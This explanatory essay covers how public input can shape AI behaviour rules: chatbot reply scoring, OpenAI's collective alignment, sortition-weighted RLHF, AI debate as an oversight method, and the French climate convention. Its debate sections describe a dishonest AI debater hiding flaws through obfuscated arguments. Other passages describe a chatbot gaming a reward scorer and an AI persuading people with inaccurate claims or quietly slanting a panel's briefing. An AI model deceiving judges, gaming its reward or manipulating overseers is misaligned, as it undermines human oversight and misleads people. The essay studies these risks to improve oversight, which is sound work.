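One objective for high-risk messages is "The user takes appropriate positive action to mitigate the urgency of their situation". One rule that serves this objective requires the chatbot to give enough detail for the user to act on its recommendations immediately. Two other rules for these messages require it to acknowledge the user's distress at once, which serves the value of compassion, and to avoid unsolicited advice on personal decisions, which serves the objective of avoiding impulsive actions.

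The rest of this example is an illustration with made-up weights and scores. A man writes that he has not slept for four nights, since his wife threatened to leave, and can no longer work. The first reply expresses sympathy, tells him to divorce her before she divorces him, and recommends relaxation exercises without describing any. The second expresses the same sympathy, explains one exercise step by step, and gives no advice about the marriage.

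| Rule | Weight | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Acknowledge distress at once | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Give enough detail to act on | 0.4 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Avoid unsolicited personal advice | 0.3 | −1 | 1 |
| Score | | 0.08 | 1.00 |

The first reply scores (0.6 − 0.2 − 0.3) / 1.3 ≈ 0.08 because its sympathetic opening slightly outweighs everything else, including the advice to divorce. Konya and colleagues suggest that developers could block replies below a chosen score, but a filter that blocked only negative scores would let this one through. A developer could avoid this by making some rules absolute, so that sympathy can't make up for breaking them.

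### Where the chain can break

The objectives may be too vague. In the example above, somebody has to decide what counts as "appropriate" action. For a suicidal user, one expert may favour calling the emergency services and another phoning a friend first. The 96 per cent who support the objective have not said whether a chatbot should press someone to involve the police, which is partly a question of values.

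Participants ranked the objectives by importance, but the score doesn't use the ranking. Konya and colleagues give every objective the same weight because support was nearly unanimous, but people can all support two aims and still consider one far more important.

The rules may also fail to serve the objectives. The weights reflect what experts expect to happen, and nobody checked whether users felt better or came to less harm. The researchers did compare each rule's weight with how well its scores tracked the experts' ratings of whole replies. For informational messages, rules with larger weights tended to track the ratings better, with a correlation of 0.418. For high-risk messages, where a mistake could be most serious, the correlation was close to zero, at 0.006. Neither figure is precise because there were so few rules. Giving all the rules equal weight reduced the overall correlation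 only slightly, from 0.842 to 0.833.

The experts' opinion of a reply also may not match its effect. Suppose that their ratings have a correlation of 0.6 with the real benefit to users. Even if the score has a correlation of 0.84 with the ratings, its correlation with the benefit could be anything from 0.07 to 0.94:

0.84 × 0.6 ± √((1 − 0.84²) × (1 − 0.6²)) ≈ 0.50 ± 0.43

Good agreement at each link therefore doesn't guarantee good agreement between the two ends of the chain.

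Finally, the scorer may misinterpret a rule or apply the wrong set of rules. One rule for informational messages requires the chatbot to check users' claims against the facts without being rude, and a model may credit the fact-checking but miss the rudeness. A suicidal person may ask about a dangerous dose and pretend it is for a school essay. If the scorer classifies this as a request for information, it will reward citing good sources and never apply the emergency rules. Konya and colleagues did not test how accurately the model sorted messages. To find out whether a bad score comes from the scorer or the rules, a developer could have experts score some replies by hand using the same rules.

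The scores could also become less reliable once a developer trains a chatbot to maximise them. The chatbot might learn to open every reply with sympathy and to give detailed instructions whether or not they help. The 65 test replies can't show how accurately the scorer would rate such replies, so the developer would need to check it again after training. Members of the public should take part in that check, because nobody in this study asked the citizens who endorsed the objectives what they thought of the replies.

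### What lawyers notice in a case

General principles become harder to apply when the details of a case matter. Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024) studied this in *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But* with 20 legal experts, 12 of them practising attorneys. The researchers, three of whom also worked on *Chain of Alignment*, collected 33 realistic questions from an online forum and from legal practice, mostly about everyday matters such as divorce, housing and employment. In seven Zoom workshops, experts picked a few cases, chose among seven types of reply, ranging from a refusal to a recommendation of what to do, and then explained their choices to each other.

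In one case, a user who denies committing a crime has been given a lie detector test by the police and asks whether a court can use the result. Under the public's 2023 constitution, the chatbot should "provide information in the most thoughtful, truthful and honest manner". That doesn't settle whether it should explain the law in general, ask where the user lives, or recommend a next step. The answer to the user's question may depend on the state. What the user tells the chatbot may not be confidential, and the chatbot may break rules against practising law without a licence. In California, for example, paralegals may look up information for people but may not give legal advice.

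The researchers identified 25 considerations that affected the experts' choices, including the user's age, location and intentions, whether the case was criminal or civil, and what was at stake. Even if each had only two possible values, there would be 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million, combinations. No assembly or group of lawyers could write a rule for each. The experts tended to prefer a general approach in which the chatbot gives information and helps users work out the right questions to ask, but doesn't deliver a legal judgement.

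The experts sometimes disagreed, and not only about law. One of the 25 considerations is a user's resources. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may be better off with an imperfect answer than with none. Citizens can debate how much risk of bad advice to accept in exchange for that help, a question in which lawyers have a commercial interest. The experts could settle the cases that depend on law and pass a few that depend on values to a mini-public, with an explanation of why they disagreed.

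### OpenAI asks about cases

OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution is its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge example replies instead of general principles. Participants ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. A language model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

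The 80 per cent agreement is weaker support for the Spec than it seems. The model that applied the Spec had already been trained on data about human preferences, so its judgements may have matched people's partly for that reason. OpenAI acknowledges this and adds that a different model might interpret the same text differently.

Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, and OpenAI decided which to adopt in an internal review. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a secondary account, the company accepted a change on political content written for a broad audience. It did not adopt proposals to allow erotica for adults or political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI did not take the final wording back to the participants.

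OpenAI had a reasonable argument for not simply following the rankings. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and one tailored political message may look harmless even though millions of them could amount to a propaganda campaign. But this is also a good reason to brief people properly. A citizens' jury could hear evidence about mass persuasion and then decide how much free expression to give up to prevent it. Instead, OpenAI's staff weighed free expression against that risk on the public's behalf.

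The same participants also wrote and rated criteria for a good reply to each prompt. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 of these criteria, covering 986 prompts, in *CoVal*. Some of the criteria conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the chatbot should avoid religious commentary unless the user requests it, and another is that it should include the relevant Islamic context.

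The researchers turned the criteria into scores in two ways. The full version keeps conflicting criteria and weights each criterion by its average rating and the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion that 16 people rated counts only twice as much as one that a single person rated equally highly (16^¼ = 2). The shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt. It is easier to use but often favours the dominant views.

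In a new test with 982 people and 140 of the prompts, individuals preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75 per cent of pairs. They therefore predict the group's preferences better than an individual's, as one would expect when members disagree. Hitzig and colleagues released the data for others to study and say that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's. The release itself did not change any rules in the Model Spec.

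### Drawing lots among the people who rate replies

Companies also shape their models by training them on people's choices between replies, and the people who make those choices are rarely a representative sample. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, apply the lottery used for citizens' assemblies to this data. From an existing international pool of raters, they drew a panel of 145 that matched US adults in seven respects, including age, education and religion, and trained models only on the panel's choices. In a second version, they kept everybody's choices but weighted each person by their chance of being drawn. If π is that chance, k the size of the panel and L a person's average training error, the model minimises

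(1/k) × Σ πL

Someone with a 60 per cent chance of selection therefore counts three times as much as someone with a 20 per cent chance. This weighting gives the same training objective as using one panel at a time and averaging over many draws, but it doesn't discard any data.

The researchers compared the models by how well they followed the 75 clauses of the public constitution from 2023. Models trained on the panel's ratings ranked first under all six methods of combining the comparisons, and weighting the whole pool's ratings worked better than using them unweighted. The advantage grew with model size, though the largest model tested was small by current standards. The result suggests that who rates the replies matters. But the raters never met or heard evidence, some of the panel lived outside the United States, and the main experiments used only one draw of the panel. This was an academic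 study on Meta's open Llama models, and it did not change any company's rules.

### The company keeps the last word

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its constitution. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was moving from a simple list of principles to teaching its chatbot how to think. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic staff, several Claude models and other contributors as its authors, and thanks external reviewers. A list like the one from 2023 is easier to assemble from separate public votes than a long document whose parts explain and qualify one another. Public input to the new constitution would probably require people to discuss whole passages or difficult cases.

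*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* argues that the new constitution makes Anthropic the authority on questions that belong to legislatures and the public, and that it is so thorough that those questions look settled. Publishing the constitution gives critics a text to dispute, but *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* points out that the document doesn't specify who must approve changes. A mini-public that wanted to amend it would not know whom it had to convince, or whether the company would have to give reasons for refusing.

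## Lay judges of expert arguments: breaking a hard question into parts

Oregon's commissioners, NICE and the designers of chatbot rules mostly asked citizens about values and left the technical judgements to experts. Citizens could make some of those judgements if somebody first broke them into parts that an untrained person can check, a method called decomposition. A panel may be unable to tell whether a company has tested a new AI model adequately, but it could check whether the company tested the version it plans to release, whether the testers covered every item on an agreed list, and whether an outside laboratory got the same results.

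A company that chooses how to divide up a question can leave out the awkward parts. Debate gives this job to two opponents. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, each attacks the weakest point in the other's case, and a human judge decides which answer is right.

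*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one AI system, the writer, that has made a long change to a program, and another, the critic, that looks for mistakes in it. The critic claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The writer traces the function step by step, and the critic objects to one step, which relies on a software library. The writer cites the library's manual, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version from the one in the manual. The judge now only has to look up which version the company runs. This method, called debate, depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. In an early test, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a text they had not fully read. Later experiments with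 longer debates have had better results.

### Debates about stories

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people debate questions about science fiction stories. Most of their 19 participants came from New York University's debate team. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The two debaters could read the story, and the judge could not. In each turn, a debater wrote up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters quoted from the story, which the website highlighted so that the judge could trust them. The judge asked questions, stated a probability for each answer and chose when to stop. The score was

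log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

which rewards honest probabilities and discourages endless debates.

For comparison, other judges questioned a single expert, who argued for the right answer only half the time, a setup called consultancy. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46 per cent of the mistakes after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, and in 33 per cent the judge had stopped too early. After consultancies, 52 per cent of mistakes happened because the consultant had kept the relevant evidence from the judge. More skilled experts should therefore make debate more reliable and consultancy less reliable. When GPT-4 took the experts' place, debate did no better than consultancy.

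A stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, did better the following year. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from the same collection, with three rounds and up to 150 words per argument. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after debates, 78 per cent after consultancies and 60 per cent without help. People who can read the stories score about 89 per cent on questions of this kind. Language models were worse judges, scoring 76, 54 and 48 per cent under the same three conditions.

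Khan and colleagues also made the experts more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and having a model pick the most convincing. Model judges reached the right answer more often with more persuasive debaters and less often with more persuasive consultants.

### From stories to disputed facts

People often already have opinions about vaccines or reactors, unlike judges asked about a story they haven't read. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. Debate between two copies of GPT-4o raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, and both groups gained about seven points. With a single consultant instead of a debate, accuracy fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. When judges began with the right answer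 and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only about half still had the right answer at the end.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technical developments. By design, about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a specific point in three turns of up to 100 words each. The table gives the percentage of correct human judgements in all four studies.

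| Questions | Without help | After one consultant | After a debate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stories, human debaters | about 50 | 74 | 84 |
| Stories, AI debaters | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| COVID-19 claims | 61–63 | 60 | 70 |
| Scientific developments | 41 (debate), 51 (consultant) | 49 | 58 |

Guessing would be right half the time, so 58 per cent is modest, although it is well above where those judges started. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn a belief. The judges of the stories also had quotations they could trust from the one text that settled the question. In a dispute over nuclear safety, people hold prior beliefs and there is no such text, so the lower figures are probably the better guide. Those figures have a weakness, though, because Carro and colleagues wrote the true and false statements themselves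 and had no outside experts check them.

All four studies mainly tested individual judges on questions with known answers. An assembly deciding on a policy has no known correct answer to check against, and its members talk to one another. Carro and colleagues also tested small groups. Combining the votes of people who had read the same debate raised accuracy from 43 to 62.5 per cent, or to 65 per cent when more confident members' votes counted for more. In other groups, two to four people discussed the debate for up to ten minutes, and their accuracy was 63 per cent before the discussion and 62 per cent after. An assembly would have much more time, but organisers shouldn't assume that discussion will correct the mistakes that remain after a debate.

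The judges' confidence was more useful. Judges who had read debates were right 61 per cent of the time overall, but 75 per cent of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100. They were that confident in only 28 per cent of their judgements. A panel could settle the points on which its members were that confident and ask for more evidence on the rest.

Language models reacted to the same debates differently from people, so a developer can't assume that simulated citizens will learn from a debate when real ones would. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that fall could be due to chance. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with different assigned beliefs, judges who were right but outnumbered gave up their answer 26 per cent of the time, while judges who were wrong and outnumbered switched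 to the right answer only 18 per cent of the time.

### Small mistakes add up

Suppose a panel splits a question into ten independent parts and judges each correctly 95 per cent of the time. The chance that it gets all ten right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The table repeats the calculation for other levels of accuracy. Human judges reached the first three levels after debates about scientific developments, debates about COVID-19, and debates between AI debaters about stories.

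| Right on each part | All three parts right | All ten parts right |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 58% | 20% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 34% | 3% |
| 88% | 68% | 28% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 95% |

The parts should be easier to judge than the whole questions in those experiments, or there would be no point in splitting a question. But they have to be very easy, because to have a 95 per cent chance of getting all ten parts right, the panel must judge each one correctly about 99.5 per cent of the time.

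The effect on the decision depends on how the parts fit together. Suppose a company may release a model only if it meets ten conditions. If it meets them all, the panel will still block the release 40 per cent of the time. If it fails one, the panel approves the release only by missing that failure and judging the other nine correctly:

0.05 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.03

A long list of required conditions therefore leads the panel to err mostly by stopping releases that should have gone ahead. This is tolerable for a dangerous model but not for a useful drug. If any one of ten arguments would be enough to justify release, the panel will instead often approve something it should have stopped.

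Several people can check each part. If five reviewers are each right 95 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 99.9 per cent of the time, and the majorities on all ten parts are right about 99 per cent of the time. But as with the juries on explainable AI, a misleading briefing can give all five reviewers the same wrong idea.

### When majorities contradict each other

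A panel can also have problems when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose release requires both adequate tests and an acceptable risk, and three members vote as follows.

| | Are the tests adequate? | Is the risk acceptable? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem is not limited to simple majority voting. No procedure can guarantee consistent answers to connected questions like these if it accepts any consistent combination of opinions from members, treats all members alike, and settles each question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question.

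The contradiction can involve every member. In a group of a hundred voting on ten conditions, each member might reject exactly one condition, with ten members rejecting each. Every condition would pass by 90 votes to 10, but all hundred members would oppose the release because each rejects one of the conditions.

The panel can avoid this inconsistency by voting on only some of the questions. If it decides by premises, it votes on the two conditions and derives the result from those votes, so the company can release the model. The company can't release it if the panel decides by conclusion, which means voting only on release.

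Deciding by premises is usually more accurate when the conditions are matters of fact. Suppose both conditions hold, and each of 101 members has an independent 70 per cent chance of judging each condition correctly. The majority will almost certainly be right about each condition, so a panel that decides by premises will almost certainly approve the release. But on average only 49 per cent of members (0.7 × 0.7) will accept both conditions, so a direct vote on release would reject it about 58 per cent of the time.

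Breaking the question into parts also gives the company reasons it can use. After a direct vote against release, the company can't tell what to fix, since most members think the tests are adequate and most think the risk is acceptable.

Its drawback is that the panel may reach a decision that most or even all of its members oppose. That is hard to defend when the conditions involve values, because the point of asking citizens was to find out what they would accept. Members can also vote insincerely to change the outcome. If member B sees that release is about to pass, B can block it by voting that the tests are inadequate without believing it.

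Experts can judge the tests while citizens judge the risk, much as health services separate means from aims. This is also a way of deciding by premises. Each group answers only one question, so nobody sees a contradiction, but the outcome may still be one that most of the people involved would reject.

Organisers should choose the method before anyone votes, because afterwards each side will prefer the one that suits it. If a model separately predicts the vote on each of the two conditions and the vote on release, all three predictions can be correct and still contradict each other, so the developer must also choose which of them the AI system will follow.

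### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate can avoid both problems because the judge examines only the part of the argument that the opponent picks as false. If the opponent picks correctly and the judge is right 95 per cent of the time, the verdict is right 95 per cent of the time, however many parts the argument has.

But the opponent has to find the flaw first. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe the obfuscated arguments problem, which arose in experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater splits an easy question into hard ones, so that both sides know there is a mistake somewhere but neither can find it.

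Suppose a dishonest debater claims that 8,051 is prime because no number from 2 to 89 divides it, which would prove the claim if true. The debater splits these numbers into ranges and says that each range contains no divisor. An honest opponent points to the range from 80 to 89 and then to 83, and the judge can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. If the number has 600 digits, both debaters can still check quickly that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find the divisors of a well-chosen number of that size, so the opponent can only guess which range contains one. If the debaters split the claim three times, into ten parts each time, the opponent has a one in a thousand chance of guessing the flawed part every time.

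Policy arguments can hide a flaw in a similar way. If a company's safety case for a model rests on 100 independent claims, each 99 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A critic would be right to say that at least one claim is probably false, but would lose almost any debate over a single claim.

The company could write out its whole argument in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this often fails because the version people can judge may be far too long to produce, even when the version an AI system can follow is short.

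### Betting on the parts

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead propose to let the critic express doubt without locating the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, one AI system, the prover, makes the argument, and another, the estimator, puts probabilities on it. It works like this:

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator states how likely it is to be right.
2. The prover splits the argument into parts. The estimator gives a probability for each part and for each combination of parts.
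3. The prover picks one part and says whether its probability is too low, too high or about right.
4. They split that part in turn, and continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

At the last step, the prover's reward is

d × (v − p)

where p is the estimator's probability, v is 1 if the person accepts the claim and 0 if not, and d is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Similar rewards in earlier rounds punish the estimator if its probabilities don't fit together, and the prover gets a further reward if the estimator's first probability supports its answer.

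Suppose an argument has ten parts, one of them is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can say that each part is 90 per cent likely to be true and that all ten are certainly not. If the prover picks a part at random and calls its probability too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

On average, the prover gains nothing from hiding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that a suitable estimator can limit a dishonest prover's reward, and that the estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover if each claim has just a few parts.

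An honest prover can win only if, among other assumptions, its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is 4. For an argument that needs all ten of its parts, ρ is 10. If each part is wrong 5 per cent of the time and no two are wrong together, the argument fails half the time.

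The theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is now the number of times the debaters split the argument. With three splits, this is 1/256 for the argument about the drug and 1/10,000 for the one that needs all ten parts. A reward this small could easily disappear in the noise of real training. If every available way of splitting a true argument is unstable, the honest prover may lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from a false one.

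They also assume that the honest prover knows the right answer to every part and that the human judgement at the end is correct. Lay judges who are right 58 or 70 per cent of the time fall far short of that, although the final claims should be simpler than those in the experiments. The method has been proved in theory but not yet tested. Three of the co-authors found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version and corrected it by changing the definition of stability.

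### When a machine can check the argument

In mathematics, people can sometimes avoid judging the argument themselves. A mathematician or an AI system writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from the ones before. The program catches any gap, so errors don't accumulate, no matter how long the proof is or how persuasive its author is.

In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reports that they came with a 249-page manuscript and Lean proofs of all ten. The proofs contained no "sorry", the placeholder Lean accepts for an unproved step. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its model produced the arguments, that its staff helped put them into Lean, and that it takes responsibility for their correctness.

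Somebody still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. If it defines a term wrongly, or includes a condition that nothing can satisfy, the program will accept a proof of a different claim or an empty one. Reading a statement is far less work than reading 249 pages, but for research mathematics it still takes a mathematician. Without a formal proof, experts have to check the argument as well. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents the company's attempts at ten other research problems in February 2026, reports that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

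A few parts of policy questions can be treated like this. A program can prove that an allocation rule never uses a patient's postcode, or that a piece of software never sends data to an outside address, provided its model of the system is accurate. Citizens could debate whether the rule is right and leave the proof to the program.

Proof can't settle most parts of a hard question. No program can prove that a company's tests are adequate until somebody defines "adequate", and most of the disagreement is about that definition. Other parts depend on evidence about the world, such as whether a geological fault is active or how people behave when a chatbot refuses to help. A proof can show only that a conclusion follows from assumptions about these things. Whether a risk is acceptable is not a matter of proof.

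### Advocates who out-argue people

Where no machine can check the argument, the judge has to listen to advocates, and AI systems have become very persuasive advocates. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, in written conversations about ten British policy questions. The debaters chose the questions and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They shifted people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a conversation about something else. The AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

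The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The AI was still ahead by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when they limited the AI to messages of about 50 words and made it wait about a minute and a half before replying. This is likely because the restricted AI gave less information, making about 12 factual claims per conversation compared with about 37 for the unrestricted one.

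The total number of these claims, accurate or not, predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate ones did. Whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate (correlation of 0.05). A panel that relied on its own sense of who is honest would therefore have little protection against inaccurate claims.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. This fading would do little to protect an assembly that votes soon after hearing the arguments.

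However, people in these conversations heard only one side, so the experiment resembles consultancy more than debate. Its result is a strong reason not to let a single AI system brief a panel. In Leike's proposal, an AI assistant drafts the overview and answers the participants' questions, so a slanted assistant could influence the verdict without anyone noticing. The result is also a reason not to have a human scientist debate an AI advocate without limits on length or speed, since the panel might side with the AI regardless of who was right.

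It is weaker evidence against a debate between two equally capable AI systems. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, extra persuasiveness helped the honest side more than the dishonest one. But the experiment used stories and verified quotations, and nobody has shown that the result holds for policy disputes with advocates as persuasive as those of 2026.

Organisers can gain some protection by keeping every turn short, as the debate experiments did. They can also have someone check each citation before the panel sees it, just as the experiments on stories checked quotations automatically. The checker can confirm that a study contains the figure an advocate quotes, but not that the study is right, so the other side still needs a chance to challenge the study.

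Even good safeguards may become less effective as advocates grow stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight methods in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, but every method's success rate fell as the supervised system became stronger. Organisers would therefore need to test their panels again with each new generation of advocates. They could include a few technical questions that experts have already answered and count how often the debate leads members to the correct answer.

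## The French climate convention: experts working with citizens

In 2019 and 2020, the French government had experts work with citizens more closely than in a debate, where experts argue and citizens judge. Over nine months, experts helped 150 citizens chosen by lot to write climate policy. This Citizens' Convention for Climate had to find fair ways to cut French greenhouse gas emissions to at least 40 per cent below their 1990 level by 2030. It submitted 149 proposals, some already drafted as law.

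The convention was a response to the Yellow Vests, a protest movement that began in November 2018, partly over a planned increase in the carbon tax. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass the proposals "without filter" to a referendum, parliament or the government, and asked in return for texts that were ready to use. The prime minister called the process "co-construction" but did not explain how it should work. In public administration, the term means that citizens and officials make a policy together and share responsibility for it, whereas in most citizens' assemblies the members alone are responsible for their recommendations.

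### How the convention worked

*Co-construction in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) reports what 30 researchers observed at the convention. The organisers generated 300,000 random telephone numbers, reached 11,400 people and filled quotas for age, gender, education, occupation and region. 159 people took part, 104 of them in every session. Their general political views resembled the population's, but they cared more about the environment. The convention cost €6.7 million, more than three times the OECD's average for an assembly.

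Several groups worked alongside the citizens:

| Group | Members | Task |
|---|---:|---|
| Governance committee | 15, plus two citizens in rotation | Set the agenda, invited speakers and appointed the advisers |
| Technical advisory group | 19 | Shared knowledge and assessed proposals |
| Legal committee | 6 | Rewrote proposals as draft law |
| Guarantors | 3 | Checked that the process was impartial |

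Professional facilitators led the discussions. The organisers assigned each citizen at random to one of five groups, on housing, transport, food, consumption, and production and work. They planned six sessions of three days each, and added a seventh at the citizens' request. Between sessions, the facilitators compiled the proposals, the technical advisers assessed them and the lawyers reworded them. The citizens then revised the proposals at the next session.

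In June 2020, all the members voted on 44 blocks of measures. They rejected only one, which would have cut the working week from 35 to 28 hours. Most of the others won at least 85 per cent of the vote, although each member had helped to write only about a fifth of the measures.

### How much came from the experts?

The governance committee defined the five groups in terms of energy demand, so the convention largely ignored energy supply, including nuclear power. The committee did not always explain why it had invited particular speakers or clearly separate academics from advocates. Speakers gave their views in turn but could not challenge each other's evidence. Researchers saw some advisers promote or dismiss measures, and facilitators only sometimes stepped in.

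In a survey at the seventh session, 27 of 63 respondents said outside experts had proposed measures the citizens had not thought of, and 16 said the same of the technical and legal advisers. Giraudet and colleagues call this role limited, but more than two in five respondents reported it for the outside experts. The figures are rough because fewer than half of the participants replied, and people don't always know where their ideas came from.

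Expert influence also varied by subject. The researchers thought that the measures on buildings strongly reflected expert views, while lower speed limits and rules for the food industry differed somewhat from what most experts had suggested. The convention's housing proposals (Convention citoyenne pour le climat, 2020) included compulsory energy renovation of whole buildings by 2040. Energy specialists were arguing for compulsory renovation before the citizens first met, as in négaWatt's *Pourquoi et comment rendre obligatoire la rénovation énergétique des bâtiments en France* (2019), though this doesn't prove that the citizens took the idea from négaWatt.

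The carbon tax is the best evidence that the citizens could resist expert influence. In the first session, 72 of the 136 members who answered a survey supported raising the tax to limit emissions. In the second, a few members angrily interrupted a discussion between economists, saying they were not there to make up for the government's failings on the tax. One of them pointed to a question in the researchers' survey as proof of a hidden agenda. The governance committee had planned a separate group on the tax, but dropped the idea. In the final session, 57 per cent of the 105 members who voted favoured waiting five years before discussing an increase.

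Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the citizens remained fully responsible for the proposals. Their evidence supports this insofar as the citizens could reject what the experts and organisers wanted. It can't show what the citizens would have proposed with other advisers, because there was only one convention.

The experts gave little help on the main question, which was whether the measures would together cut emissions by 40 per cent. Nobody had fully assessed this by the time of the vote. The members had only rough ratings of each measure's impact, from low to high, which they received a few days before the vote.

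### From four hours to two and a half

The transport group wanted to phase out domestic flights by 2025 on routes where a low-carbon alternative was satisfactory in price and took less than four hours. The aviation chapter, Convention citoyenne pour le climat's *Limiter les effets néfastes du transport aérien*, gives the example of Paris to Marseille, where a passenger causes 45 times as much carbon dioxide by plane as by high-speed train. The members write that they learned from speakers, experts, the advisory group and their own discussions that France would need better rail services to replace the flights.

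It is unclear who first suggested four hours. The government had used the same limit in February 2020, when it barred civil servants from flying on official trips that took up to four hours by train. The members cited that rule to support their own.

The members voted on the proposal and six other aviation proposals in a single vote, including a ban on new airports and a higher levy on tickets. Of the 135 who voted yes or no, 119 approved. Anyone who wanted fewer flights but opposed the airport ban had to accept or reject both.

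In September 2020, officials held a meeting on the aviation proposals. The agenda, DGAC's *Réunion de concertation « Trafic Aérien »* (2020), set aside 50 minutes for the limit on flights and the airport ban combined. The climate law of 22 August 2021 then banned air routes only where the train takes less than two and a half hours, according to a committee record of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. The convention's example, Paris to Marseille, takes about three hours by the fastest trains, which is within the citizens' limit but over the law's.

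Experts can measure how long a train takes and how much carbon a flight emits, but choosing between a train-time limit of four hours and one of two and a half means deciding how much to inconvenience travellers to lower emissions. A model that correctly predicted public support for "ending short flights" would still leave out the limit, which determines which flights end.

### What the government did, and how the citizens graded it

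A week after the final vote, Macron accepted 146 of the 149 proposals. He rejected a 4 per cent tax on dividends, a lower speed limit on motorways and a change to the preamble of the constitution. By 30 September, the government had wholly or partly carried out 20 per cent of the measures, according to its written reply to a question in the Assemblée nationale.

The legal committee influenced which proposals were ready for parliament. Convention citoyenne pour le climat's *Méthodologie suivie par le comité légistique pour réaliser la transcription juridique* (2020) explains that the committee prioritized the texts that were simplest to draft and the measures most likely to cut emissions. At a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, members of the convention said that 20 of the food group's 42 measures had draft legal text.

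The government rewrote the proposals in its own bill, even when they had already been drafted. The lawyers compared the two versions in Convention citoyenne pour le climat's *Analyse juridique PJL* (2021). Of 12 consumption measures, they found five equivalent in effect and seven different, six of which concerned advertising. For example, the citizens wanted to ban leaflets from letterboxes, but the bill offered a three-year local trial. They also wanted shops larger than 300 square metres to sell half their goods unpackaged by 2030. The bill instead set an aim for shops larger than 400 square metres to use 20 per cent of their sales area for unpackaged goods.

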